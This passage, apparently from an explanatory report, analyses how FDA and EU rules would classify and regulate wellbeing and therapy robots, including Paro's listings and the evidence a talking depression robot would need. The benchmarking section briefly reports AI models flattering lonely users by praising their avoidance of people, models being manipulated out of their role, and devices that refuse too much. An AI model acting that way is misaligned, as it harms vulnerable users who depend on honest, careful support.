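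To judge whether a product is low risk, the guidance recommends that makers consider whether the FDA actively regulates products "of the same type". The agency regulates apps that deliver CBT to patients, so a robot that leads users through CBT exercises might not count as low risk, even if its packaging mentions only stress. The guidance doesn't explain how similar two products have to be to count as the same type.

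Most of the January 2026 changes concern sensors. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) explains that the policy now expressly includes non-invasive products that estimate measures such as blood pressure or heart rate variability, if the results are only for wellness. A robot could therefore estimate its owner's heart rate and show how it relates to stress or sleep, but it could not use those readings to screen for or monitor a disease. If a reading was outside the usual range for wellness, the robot could suggest that seeing a health professional may be helpful, as long as it didn't name a condition or call the reading abnormal.

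This part of the guidance might discourage a useful safety feature. It rules out products with "alerts, alarms, or prompts that recommend or require specific clinical action". A robot that urges a user to call a crisis line after a suicidal remark is arguably giving such a prompt, although clinicians would want it to. The FDA probably didn't mean the sentence to apply to conversation, since it follows a discussion of bodily measurements. The same list also rules out any reference to a specific disease, and if that applied to every wellness product, it would contradict the agency's own anxiety example. Still, a cautious maker could decide that it is legally safest to have the robot change the subject. Covington also finds ambiguities in the revised policy, and the FDA could remove this one by saying that crisis referrals are acceptable.

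### When the users are patients

A robot intended for people with a diagnosis can still avoid most device rules. Under a separate policy on device software, the FDA uses enforcement discretion, which means it accepts that a product may legally be a device but chooses not to enforce the requirements because the risk is low.

The FDA's list of examples includes software that helps patients with diagnosed conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) to maintain their coping skills. It offers a "Skill of the Day", a behavioural technique or audio message to use when anxiety rises. The list also includes motivational guidance for people recovering from addiction, and apps that let a user start a prearranged emergency call. None of these is wellness software, because they are all meant to help patients with their illness.

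The policy applies to particular functions on any platform, including software that runs in or controls hardware, so a robot can benefit from it. According to the *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion for software that coaches patients in managing their health "without providing specific treatment or treatment suggestions". The FDA is likely to regulate software that analyses a patient's information and gives specific outputs or directives for treatment.

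A robot that plays a breathing exercise each morning, one the patient has already learned from a therapist, closely resembles the FDA's "Skill of the Day" example. Blossom, the crocheted robot that led students through CBT homework, resembles it less because its language model responded to each student's own thoughts and helped them think differently. If a company sold Blossom to people with anxiety disorders, the FDA would probably see that as treatment. The agency wrote its example for something much more limited, so a maker who relied on it to cover a robot that holds open-ended conversations would be taking a considerable legal risk.

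Enforcement discretion also leaves the product's legal status unchanged. The FDA says it does not intend to enforce the rules "at this time", so it could begin enforcing them later. NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), a guide for inventors, sensibly advises makers to still use testing standards where they apply and maintain a quality management system, but this advice is not binding.

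For a robot like Pepper, with different claims printed on its box, the likely results are:

| Claim on the box | Likely position under US law |
|---|---|
| "Keeps you company" | Not a device |
| "Leads gratitude exercises to help you manage stress" | Software is not a device; the wellness policy covers the hardware if it is one |
| "Coaches relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | Probably a device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if the risk is low |
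| "Reminds people with an anxiety disorder to use a coping skill they have learned" | Probably a device, but the FDA is likely to use enforcement discretion |
| "Treats generalised anxiety disorder" | A device that the FDA would expect to review before sale |

### Classes and routes to market

If the FDA regulates a device, the requirements depend on the device's class. Class I is for the lowest-risk devices, which must meet general controls such as registering the business, listing the device, running a quality system and reporting certain adverse events. Class II devices must usually also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. These can include clinical data, software testing and warnings on the label. Class III is for the highest-risk devices.

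The FDA's 2025 briefing describes the main routes to market:

- **510(k):** the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called a predicate. The FDA compares their intended uses and technology and, where necessary, their performance in tests.
- **De Novo:** the maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device, for which no predicate exists, asks the FDA to create a classification for it.
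- **Premarket approval:** the maker of a high-risk device has to demonstrate its safety and effectiveness independently, without leaning on a comparison with an earlier product.

Most Class I devices and some Class II devices are exempt from 510(k) review. Paro's Class II status therefore does not by itself mean that it was reviewed before it went on sale.

A robot that treats a mental disorder would most likely belong in Class II. The closest existing category is computerised behavioural therapy devices for psychiatric disorders (21 CFR 882.5801). It covers prescription-only devices that provide a computerised version of behavioural therapy for a specific condition, alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment (Innolitics, *21 CFR 882.5801*). The category began with reSET, an app for substance use disorders that the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2017. Scott (2025), in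 *FDA Perspective*, lists five more products in it, including Rejoyn for major depressive disorder and Daylight for generalised anxiety disorder.

The description doesn't limit the category to phones. A robot like Blossom would fit fairly well if a clinic prescribed it for a patient with depression to use between appointments. Its maker could try the 510(k) route, but would have to compare the robot with an app and address its speech recognition, its movement and the possibility that having a body changes how patients respond.

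A robot that a depressed person buys online and uses alone would not fit the classification for computerized behavioral therapy devices, because it would have no prescription and no supervising clinician. FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders* shows that labels for both patients and physicians must warn against using the device as a standalone therapy or a substitute for medication, which implies that the patient has another source of care. The robot's maker would probably need a De Novo classification.

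Not every digital treatment has to be sold by prescription. Scott lists EndeavorOTC, a product for adults with ADHD whose name refers to over-the-counter sale, under a separate regulation, 21 CFR 882.5803. The harms that regulation addresses include frustration, poorer sleep and "screen addiction", so the FDA has already treated compulsive use as a device risk and could do the same for a robot. The risks listed for behavioural therapy devices are narrower. They include treatment that doesn't work and lets the condition worsen, software failures that delay access, and mistakes in using the device, but not becoming too attached to it.

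No wellbeing robot had set a precedent by late 2025. The FDA reported then that it had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. It had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices of any kind. eCFR's *Neurological Therapeutic Devices*, the official list of device types in the relevant part of the regulations, had no category for social or companion robots in July 2026. The first maker to seek authorisation for a talking robot would also have to satisfy the FDA about its language model, and the agency has only begun to specify what evidence that requires.

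### Paro's biofeedback listing

Paro reached the market through a much older category. *PARO Robot* (2020), its entry in the US government's device database, AccessGUDID, describes a baby seal robot for "psycho-physiological biofeedback". The listed uses are treating pain, anxiety, depression, sleep problems and behavioural issues such as agitation and wandering, and rehabilitating speech, swallowing and fine motor skills. The entry names patients with dementia, cancer, PTSD, brain injury and Parkinson's disease. These uses are medical purposes under the statute and fall far outside the general wellness policy.

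The entry gives Paro the product code for biofeedback devices, which 21 CFR 882.5050 puts in Class II. Innolitics' *HCC · Device, Biofeedback* describes such a device as giving a patient a visual or auditory signal that reflects something happening in the body, such as brain waves, muscle activity or skin temperature, so that the patient can learn to control it voluntarily. Innolitics' *EMG RETRAINER* describes a typical case, a machine that the FDA cleared in 1997. The machine detects the electrical signals that muscles produce and displays the activity, so a patient trying to relax a muscle can see whether the muscle is relaxing.

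Paro does not obviously do this. JETRO's *PARO Robots Announces Launch of Sales and Delivery in the U.S* (2009), a press release from the seller and a Japanese trade agency, says that Paro's sensors respond to touch, light, sound, temperature and posture, and that it imitates an animal. Someone who strokes Paro can learn from its response that it sensed the touch, but not how tense their own muscles are. The regulation requires a signal that corresponds to a physiological parameter, and the database entry doesn't identify one, though one could argue that a calm seal reflects a calm person.

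The category also has a 510(k) exemption, dating from the FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemptions From Premarket Notification; Class II Devices* (1998). It covers only prescription, battery-powered biofeedback devices for relaxation training and muscle re-education. On a generous reading, relief of anxiety might count as relaxation training and swallowing exercises as muscle re-education, but depression, pain and wandering are much harder to fit under either use.

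The FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification Requirements; Class I Devices* (2001) explains that a device also loses this kind of exemption, and so needs a 510(k), if its intended use differs from that of legally marketed devices of the same type or if it relies on a different fundamental technology. A furry robot for people with dementia seems at risk of losing the exemption on both grounds when compared with a muscle monitor.

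### Did the FDA review any evidence?

The FDA almost certainly did not review Paro before it went on sale. JETRO's press release says that the seller received a "Class II exempt pre-marketing notification" from the FDA on September 21, 2009. The phrase is muddled, because the maker of an exempt device doesn't have to submit a premarket notification, but it suggests that the seller relied on the biofeedback exemption. Paro's entry in the device database gives no premarket submission number and says "Not Available/Not Released". Innolitics lists the 20 most recent biofeedback devices that the FDA had cleared, going back to September 2001, and Paro is not among them.

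However, Beudamed's *PARO Robots*, a third-party copy of FDA registration data, shows a biofeedback listing created in November 2013 and marks it as not exempt from 510(k) clearance. The mark may only reflect that some biofeedback devices are exempt and others are not. If Paro itself were not exempt, it should have a 510(k) clearance, but none appears in the list for its product code. The best explanation is that the maker decided Paro qualified for the exemption, then registered its business and listed the robot.

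Device makers use registration and listing to tell the FDA who they are and what they sell. The FDA's *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration Certificates* says that an entry in the database "does NOT denote approval, clearance, or authorization". The agency doesn't issue registration certificates. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*, a company misbrands its device if it uses registration to create an impression of official approval.

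Descriptions of Paro often make its status sound more impressive than this. AIST, the institute where its inventor works, says the United States "approved" Paro as a therapeutic medical device in 2009. AIST's *PARO for Emotional Support*, a profile for prospective partners, says that the FDA "certified" it and that Medicare and private insurers accept claims for prescribed biofeedback therapy with the robot. SAEM's *PARO Robot-AIST*, an exhibitor's entry for a 2026 conference, mentions Class II status and then calls Paro "a proven clinical intervention". A nurse or insurer who read these would probably assume that the FDA had looked at trials.

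The listing has some value for patients, because a maker exempt from 510(k) review must still follow the other rules. The FDA's *Class I and Class II Device Exemptions* says quality system requirements apply to devices of every class unless a regulation makes an exception. Paro's maker also has to report certain adverse events. A company selling the Familiar as a wellness product would have neither duty under device law.

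The FDA could still decide that Paro's maker chose the wrong category. It did something similar with Ekso Bionics, which makes a robotic suit that helps paralysed people walk. *FDA Says it Will Regulate Robotic Exoskeletons* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that the company had believed its suit was a low-risk Class I device, exempt from review. The FDA told the company in December 2014 that the suit would need premarket review, and later confirmed that it would regulate all powered exoskeletons as moderate-risk devices.

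If the FDA took the same view of Paro, the maker would have to find a suitable predicate or request a De Novo classification, and would probably have to submit clinical evidence. The FDA says trials of digital mental health devices typically use a control that matches the device in everything except the therapeutic element. Moyle and colleagues came close to that design when they compared Paro with a switched-off Paro, but their results would not support claims about depression or pain.

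## What would a talking robot have to prove to be authorised in the United States?

Paro's maker seems to have sold it in the United States without showing the FDA a trial. But the maker of a talking robot that treats depression would probably have to run a randomised trial comparing the robot with a convincing imitation of it, and show how often the robot misses signs that a user is in danger. The FDA has not settled what further evidence it wants for generative AI, which produces new text, speech or images.

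### The trial the FDA normally expects

The maker first has to name a condition that the robot is meant to treat. According to the FDA's 2025 briefing paper for its advisory committee, each digital mental health device authorised so far is for a specific condition, such as insomnia. A claim that the robot improves wellbeing would not be enough. Higher scores on Ryff's scale, the questionnaire used in the Jibo and VITA trials, would not help much either, unless the maker could show that they meant a real improvement for patients with that condition.

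The maker also has to choose its outcome measures before the trial starts. Otherwise it could measure many outcomes and report only those that improved. The trial's length should suit the disorder and the expected treatment, so the 15 days that students spent with Blossom would look short for depression, which can last for months.

The control group is the hardest part to design. People in mental health trials often improve whatever they receive, partly because they expect to and partly because someone is paying attention to them. This placebo response is high, so the FDA typically expects a sham or an active control. A good sham takes as much time as the real device, feels similar to use, and has similar content with the therapeutic part removed. Before the main trial, the maker should also check that participants can't easily tell which version they have.

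For a robot like Blossom, the sham could be the same robot, with the same voice and movements, chatting about something neutral. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the FDA's advisory committee, suggested comparing a therapy chatbot with a bot that talks about the weather, or with a mindfulness app. Law360 reports that the committee supported rigorous studies but did not settle what a fair control would be.

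Using a weather robot as the sham has two problems. Depressed people who signed up for therapy may soon guess that they are not getting it, and the robot's company may itself relieve depression. If both groups improved equally, the maker could not claim that its CBT exercises worked, even if patients were better off for having a robot. A sham that removes only the treatment is hard to imagine for a robot whose whole treatment is company.

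### What the advisory committee wanted

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, discussed a hypothetical LLM product that treats major depressive disorder in adults who are not in therapy. A health professional would prescribe it, and the patient would then use it alone at home.

The committee thought such a product could help people get treatment sooner, especially in rural areas. But members wanted a health professional to examine each patient first, partly because drug use or a metabolic illness can cause psychiatric symptoms. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that the patient and professional should agree in advance on what to do if symptoms get worse. Developers could also include a one-tap button for getting further help. On a robot, this could be a physical button, which would still work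 if the speech recognition failed.

Members wanted tougher comparisons than a waiting list, which means that even the Therabot trial would fall short. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the official minutes, they also wanted trials to:

- exclude as few people as possible
- measure how well patients function in daily life, as well as their depression scores
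- report how often the device misses a safety problem
- begin with clinician oversight and proceed in steps

The first of these would be a big change for robot researchers, who have mostly screened out the people at greatest risk. The last matters because human oversight can make a product look safer than it is. Staff monitored the messages in the Therabot trial, so its results can't show that the chatbot would be safe without monitoring.

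The FDA then asked about riskier versions of the product. The committee would consider over-the-counter sale to people with an existing diagnosis only if their depression was mild. The maker would need evidence as strong as that required for supervised use, and a reliable way to verify the diagnosis. Members worried much more about a product that diagnoses and treats people who have never seen a professional, because it would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts. They saw the most risk in a product that did this for several conditions related to sadness. For people aged 21 or under, they wanted large separate trials and continuous clinician oversight, and they were strongly uncomfortable with over-the-counter use.

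A home companion is more like the riskiest of these products than the original one. Anyone can buy it, it responds to sadness of any kind, and no professional is involved. If its maker wanted to claim that it treats depression, it would be far easier to start by selling it on prescription for one diagnosis.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, objected to rigid rules that limit a product to one diagnosis or require a prescription. He pointed out that patients often have several disorders, and that many people already use unregulated language models for support. His argument is stronger against the single-diagnosis limit than against the prescription requirement, since a trial can enrol patients with several disorders and still keep a clinician involved. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research organisation NCHR, argued that devices for major depression should not be available over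 the counter. She doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed a warning label.

The committee also listed overuse and dependence among the risks, and wanted makers to track possible overuse after sale. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described patients whose attachment to AI tools had undermined their plans to see more people. His anecdotes are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but robot trials have been too short to detect this harm, and a maker should expect the FDA to ask about it.

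### How the FDA might judge risk

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper discusses. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the paper's ideas for evaluating devices before sale appear to fit existing processes, but its ideas for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers.

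Formal policy could take years. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years after that, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The public could comment on the FDA's new discussion paper until October 19, 2026. For now, a robot maker can use it to guess what reviewers will ask, but meeting every suggestion in it would not guarantee authorisation.

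The FDA's starting point is that ordinary software testing may not work for generative AI. Testers usually try a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for this "to be practical".

It therefore proposes to begin with the risk of each function, using a grid with two axes. The horizontal axis is how independently the function acts, and it has four levels:

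1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, such as by telling a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action by itself.

The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies seek authorisation, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice about whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department is high, even though both are only advice.

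A clinic might prescribe a robot to a woman with depression to lead her through a CBT exercise each evening. The robot also listens for signs that she may be suicidal and, if it detects any, tells her to call a crisis line. This function is at the second level of independence because it directs her to act. It is near the top of the other axis because she could die if the robot misses a sign. If the robot called emergency services itself, the function would move to the fourth level of independence.

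According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so having the robot add "talk to your doctor" would not make an output less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that functions for patients may carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. A conversation can become more directive as it continues, so the FDA would consider whole conversations as well as single replies.

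False alarms also matter. A robot that urged the woman to call a crisis line after every gloomy remark would never miss an emergency, but she would probably learn to ignore it or stop telling it how she felt.

The CBT exercise is harder to place than the crisis function. The FDA's examples distinguish advice from the action that follows, but in talking therapy the conversation is the treatment. The exercise could be at the second level, because the patient still has to do it, or at the fourth, because the robot delivers treatment with no clinician present. The fourth level seems to fit better when a patient uses the robot alone at home. The FDA should include a therapy example in any guidance, because the choice of level could greatly change how much evidence a maker needs.

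Covington points out that the grid doesn't determine whether a function is a medical device. It also doesn't clearly correspond to Classes I, II and III.

### Benchmarking the whole robot

The FDA compares its approach to the way doctors qualify. Doctors take standard exams, which don't cover every possible patient, then practise in realistic settings, and their assessment continues after they qualify. For a device, the first step is benchmarking, which means standard tests that don't involve patients.

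The FDA suggests ten areas to test. Three cover safety: recognising danger and escalating, staying within the device's role, and admitting uncertainty. Four cover clinical skill, including communication and gathering information. Two cover the device's reliability over repeated runs and long conversations, and for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy. The last applies only to agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps.

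These tests would catch several of the failures researchers have already found. The safety tests check whether the device reassures users too much and whether users can emotionally manipulate it into leaving its role. They would be a good check on models like those that praised lonely users for avoiding people when Lalwani and Salam told the models to be strongly validating. A device can also fail by refusing too much, so a robot that declined every difficult subject would not pass.

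The FDA would test the final product as people will use it, rather than the language model alone. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that good benchmark results for the underlying model are therefore unlikely to be enough. This makes sense for robots in particular, because speech recognition can fail however good the language model is. The seven speech recognition packages that Blossom's builders rejected would have failed the accent tests. A maker that switched to a small model to keep conversations inside the house would have to test that version.

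### Clinical confirmation

The second step is to find out whether the device works in clinical use or something close to it. Innolitics lists five methods in order of increasing rigour, and all of them could apply to the imagined robot's crisis function:

| Method | How it could work for the crisis function |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The software analyses recordings of real patients, and clinicians check what it missed |
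| Shadow deployment | The software listens to real sessions and logs its warnings without showing them, while a clinician looks after the patient |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors talk to the robot, and some of them hint at suicide |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the robot responded in real cases |
| Prospective study | Patients use the robot while researchers track what happens to them, sometimes in a randomised trial |

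The first two methods suit functions that detect something but are much less useful for therapy. A recorded patient can't respond to what the robot would have said, and a robot whose replies stay hidden can't hold a conversation. Tests with actors can show whether the robot leads an exercise properly, but not whether the exercise relieves depression.

Although the FDA says that a device might not need a prospective study "in every case", a maker that wants to claim its robot treats depression will probably need one. The FDA's existing rules for behavioural therapy devices call for well-controlled clinical trials, and the discussion paper doesn't change those rules.

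One of the paper's questions could nevertheless make trials easier to pass. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would otherwise receive, which might be delayed treatment or none. For depression, a comparison with no treatment would have the same problem as one with a waiting list. It would fairly estimate the benefit of making a robot available, since many people who can't get a therapist get no treatment. But it would be weak evidence that the robot's therapy works, because a friendly robot with no therapeutic content might pass too.

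### Monitoring after sale

The third step is postmarket monitoring. The FDA is considering three methods: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking whether performance drifts as users or software change. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards were stronger.

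This exchange is worth considering because small trials can easily miss rare harms. Suppose a robot seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 200 robot users would have only about an 18% chance of including even one such case. Monitoring thousands of users would be much more likely to reveal the problem, but only after some of them had been harmed.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, arguing that trials before sale can bankrupt small companies and test only one version of a product. The firm has a commercial interest in easier authorisation, but it is right that a trial provides less evidence about a product whose model later changes. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite view. He told the advisory committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later, and that it should deal with drift before authorisation.

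It would be sensible to gather evidence about some of a wellbeing robot's possible harms before sale and about others afterwards. The maker should test responses to suicidal remarks before sale, since it can do so with actors and benchmarks. Rare reactions and slow changes in a person's social life need longer observation. However, none of the FDA's three methods would reliably detect social withdrawal, because they mostly examine what the device says, so the maker would also have to ask users how often they see other people.

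Monitoring also matters when the robot runs on another company's model. If ChatGPT's developer updated the model behind a robot like VITA, the robot's behaviour could change even though its maker had done nothing. Arnold & Porter describe possible remedies, from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it. A maker could also agree a plan with the FDA that sets out which changes it may make without a new submission. The simplest protection would be a contract that lets the maker keep using the tested version until it has tested the new one.

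### Collecting evidence through TEMPO

The FDA is already letting some companies gather evidence after their products reach patients, through a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO). On July 22, the FDA (2026) announced the first participant, Dexcom (Reuter, 2026), which is best known for glucose monitors. Devices in the pilot are exempt from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect real-world data through Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people.

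Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) says the government is letting medical AI "reach patients first and prove its safety later". That is blunt, but taking part in TEMPO is different from authorisation. It lets a maker collect evidence, and patients should not take it as a sign that the FDA has found the product effective.

A voice agent that delivers CBT, such as Limbic's, would be a much closer precedent for a talking robot than a glucose monitor. But Limbic's participation in TEMPO is unconfirmed, so robot makers shouldn't rely on that precedent.

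Real-world data would also be weaker evidence for a therapy robot than for a glucose monitor, whose readings can be checked with a blood test. Depressed patients who feel better after three months with a robot might have improved without it, a problem that also weakens the Jibo results. A maker in such a pilot would still need a comparison group to show that its robot had helped.

### What the FDA has authorised

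The FDA has authorised digital devices for conditions including ADHD, insomnia, depression, anxiety disorders, substance use disorders and eating disorders. On July 30, 2026, it also cleared Motivista, a prescription digital treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page published by an app company, says that Motivista is not conversational AI. It also reports that none of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices as of September 29, 2026 was a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

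The FDA's statements on this seem inconsistent. In its 2025 briefing, it says that none of the AI devices it has authorised is for mental health uses. But the briefing also counts autism as a mental illness and lists authorised aids for diagnosing it in children, which analyse patient data and give clinicians a statistical estimate. The FDA describes the digital mental health devices authorised so far, which would include these aids, as non-AI technologies. That would resolve the inconsistency, but software of this kind could use AI, and if any of the aids does, the briefing is wrong.

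The meeting minutes contain a narrower, more reliable statement. Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told the committee that none of the authorised devices involved *generative* AI for mental health conditions. An autism aid can use AI to calculate a probability without generating conversation, so its authorisation doesn't contradict her statement.

Sources also disagree about whether medical devices of any kind use generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market did. Innolitics, however, says that the FDA cleared a clinician-supervised LLM function made by UpDoc in December 2025. The two sources may define a generative AI device differently. Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so fixed rules appear to govern the medical decisions while the language model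 handles the conversation.

A robot maker could copy that design. VITA's dialogue manager already selects the kind of response, and fixed rules could also select the exercises and handle emergencies. This would make the robot's decisions much easier to test. The design would be less reassuring for therapy than for most medical tasks, though, because a badly worded reply can do harm even when the robot chooses the right exercise.

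## When do EU and UK law treat a wellbeing robot as a medical device?

In the EU and the UK, a wellbeing robot is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if it poses very little risk. Device law therefore covers a robot sold to treat or prevent depression, but usually not one sold for company or gratitude exercises. The two systems differ more in what they require before sale. A talking robot that treats depression would probably need an independent review in the EU, whereas in Great Britain its maker might be able to certify it without one.

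### The EU definition

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. Article 2(1) defines a medical device as an instrument, apparatus, piece of software or other article that its manufacturer intends for one or more "specific medical purposes". These include diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. As in the US, a product that works mainly like a drug doesn't count as a medical device.

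"Prevention" is the word in the definition most likely to cover a coaching robot. If a maker promised that its robot would prevent mental health problems, which the Cambridge researchers hope to do, the robot would have a medical purpose. The definition also includes modifying a "physiological or pathological process or state", which, read literally, could cover a robot that slows its owner's breathing, much like the American wording about bodily functions. But the EU list is explicitly one of medical purposes, so the maker of a robot that merely relaxes people has a good argument that it isn't a medical device.

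Recital 19, which explains the law's aims but isn't binding, supports that argument. It explains that a program meant only to support someone's lifestyle or wellbeing falls outside the definition. The recital mentions only software, but a robot's hardware doesn't need its own exclusion because a machine with no medical purpose doesn't meet the definition. EU law therefore avoids the American distinction between a wellness robot's software and its hardware.

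The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran takes a similar view of apps. Those for mindfulness, stress management or better sleep may fall outside the Regulation, while those that address mental illness need careful handling. A maker that misclassifies its app may have to recall it, and the firm estimates that getting it certified and back on sale can take at least 9 to 12 months.

Whether a wellbeing robot is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it, not on its level of risk. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for whether software is a medical device. The group represents the EU's member states, and its guidance is influential but not binding. In the US, a robot that reminds people with an anxiety disorder to use a coping skill could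 be covered by the FDA's choice not to enforce the rules. In the EU, the same robot would be a device even if it were harmless. Device law would not cover a companion robot, even a harmful one, unless its maker had given it a medical purpose.

As an exception, the Regulation covers some products with no medical purpose, such as certain aesthetic products, because they work like medical devices and carry similar risks. The EU could do the same for companion robots, but it would have to argue that they work like therapy robots and carry similar risks.

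National authorities decide borderline cases one by one, so two countries could reach different conclusions about the same robot. The Commission can settle such a disagreement for the whole EU after consulting the Medical Device Coordination Group. Evidence of a robot's purpose includes its labelling, its sales material and the maker's own clinical evaluation. The EU's top court has so far put most weight on what the maker intends.

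### A robot's body and its software

EU law puts medical devices into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of increasing risk. The maker of a Class I device can usually declare that it meets the requirements. From Class IIa upwards, a notified body, an accredited independent organisation, has to check the device. The European Union's *Classification Rules* (2017), an annex to the Regulation, contain 22 rules, and a talking robot could come under several of them.

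A robot runs on electricity and converts it into movement and sound, so it is what the Regulation calls an active device. The rules for active devices are mostly about energy and measurement:

- **Rule 9** puts therapeutic devices that administer energy to the body, or exchange energy with it, in Class IIa, or in IIb if they do so in a potentially hazardous way.
- **Rule 10** puts devices for diagnosis and monitoring in Class IIa or IIb if, for example, they allow direct diagnosis or monitor vital processes such as breathing.
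- **Rule 13** puts all other active devices in Class I.

Rule 11 covers software. Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in Class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Any software that the rule doesn't otherwise cover is in Class I. The Medical Device Coordination Group explains that software usually endangers people through wrong, incomplete or late information, and rarely through energy. A talking robot could cause harm in the same way.

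A robot is both a machine and a program, so the rules for hardware and software have to be applied together. Software that drives a device, or influences its use, takes the same class as the device. If the software also has a medical purpose of its own, the group's guidance is to classify it by that purpose, but never in a lower class than the hardware. Where several rules apply, the strictest one is used. RAPS quotes the group's example of a laser scanner used to look for skin cancer. The scanner is in Class IIa, but its control software also diagnoses cancer, which puts the software in Class III.

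The code that makes a robot seal wag its tail when petted only drives the hardware. Code that leads a depressed person through CBT has its own medical purpose, so Rule 11 applies. The group says it doesn't matter where the software runs, so a maker couldn't get a lower class for a therapy program by installing it in a Class I seal.

### Why Paro is in Class I

Paro is an example of a therapeutic robot in the lowest class of medical device. Leobotics' *Personal assistance robot Paro Inno'Med*, a seller's page for the French market, describes it as a "Class 1 Medical Device" for people with Alzheimer's disease and related disorders, or with motor and sensory impairments. According to the page, Paro offers the benefits of animal therapy, including lower blood pressure, less anxiety and "prevention of depression". These are medical purposes, so Paro clearly qualifies as a medical device.

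Leobotics doesn't explain the class, but this is the likely reasoning. Paro doesn't treat people by putting energy into their bodies, so Rule 9 doesn't apply. It doesn't diagnose or monitor anyone, so Rule 10 doesn't apply either. That leaves Rule 13, which puts the robot in Class I. Paro's AI software drives the hardware by choosing the robot's movements and tone of voice, so it takes the same class.

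This reasoning is weakest on the software. Paro's responses distinguish it from a plush toy, so one could argue that the software delivers the therapy and doesn't only move the flippers. Rule 11 would then be relevant, although it is hard to say what information Paro provides or what decision anyone bases on it. Paro may also have been classified before May 2021, when the Medical Device Regulation began to apply. The EU directive that the Regulation replaced had no equivalent of Rule 11.

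Paro is in a higher class in the US, Class II, but neither classification appears to have required an outside body to examine trials before sale. Class I does impose some duties, including a clinical evaluation, in which the maker must collect and assess the evidence for its claims. The large Australian trial of Paro would be an obvious study to assess first, but it would give little support to the claim of "prevention of depression".

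### Therapy by conversation

Rule 11 is harder to apply to a robot that talks. Suppose a robot guides a patient with an anxiety disorder through a breathing exercise. On a literal reading, the robot is delivering a therapy that somebody has already chosen, not providing information for a therapeutic decision, so it would count as "all other software", in Class I.

The Medical Device Coordination Group disagrees. It treats the phrase about information and decisions as a general description of how medical device software works, so nearly all such software starts in Class IIa. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, reads the rule more narrowly because the Regulation distinguishes prevention and prediction from diagnosis and treatment, which leaves room for some medical software in Class I. The group's general statement also fits badly with its own examples, which place a fertility app and an app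 that helps people with communication disorders to speak in Class I. The rule's wording gives the narrow reading reasonable support, but a maker who relied on it for a depression robot would be taking a risk, because the national authorities endorsed the group's guidance.

According to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025), the group's revised guidance came out on June 17, 2025. A late draft from May 2025 classifies three kinds of software for depression:

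| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides results that a specialist uses to decide on cognitive therapy | IIa |
| Scores a person's depression from their symptoms | IIb |
| Delivers cognitive therapy and adapts it using its own diagnostic results | III |

The first two classes come from a grid that combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the importance of the software's output. The group counts depression as serious but not critical. Software that treats or diagnoses a serious condition is in Class IIb, while software that only guides or informs a professional's decisions is in IIa. A robot that treated depression with no specialist involved would probably be in IIb, although the group describes the grid as only indicative.

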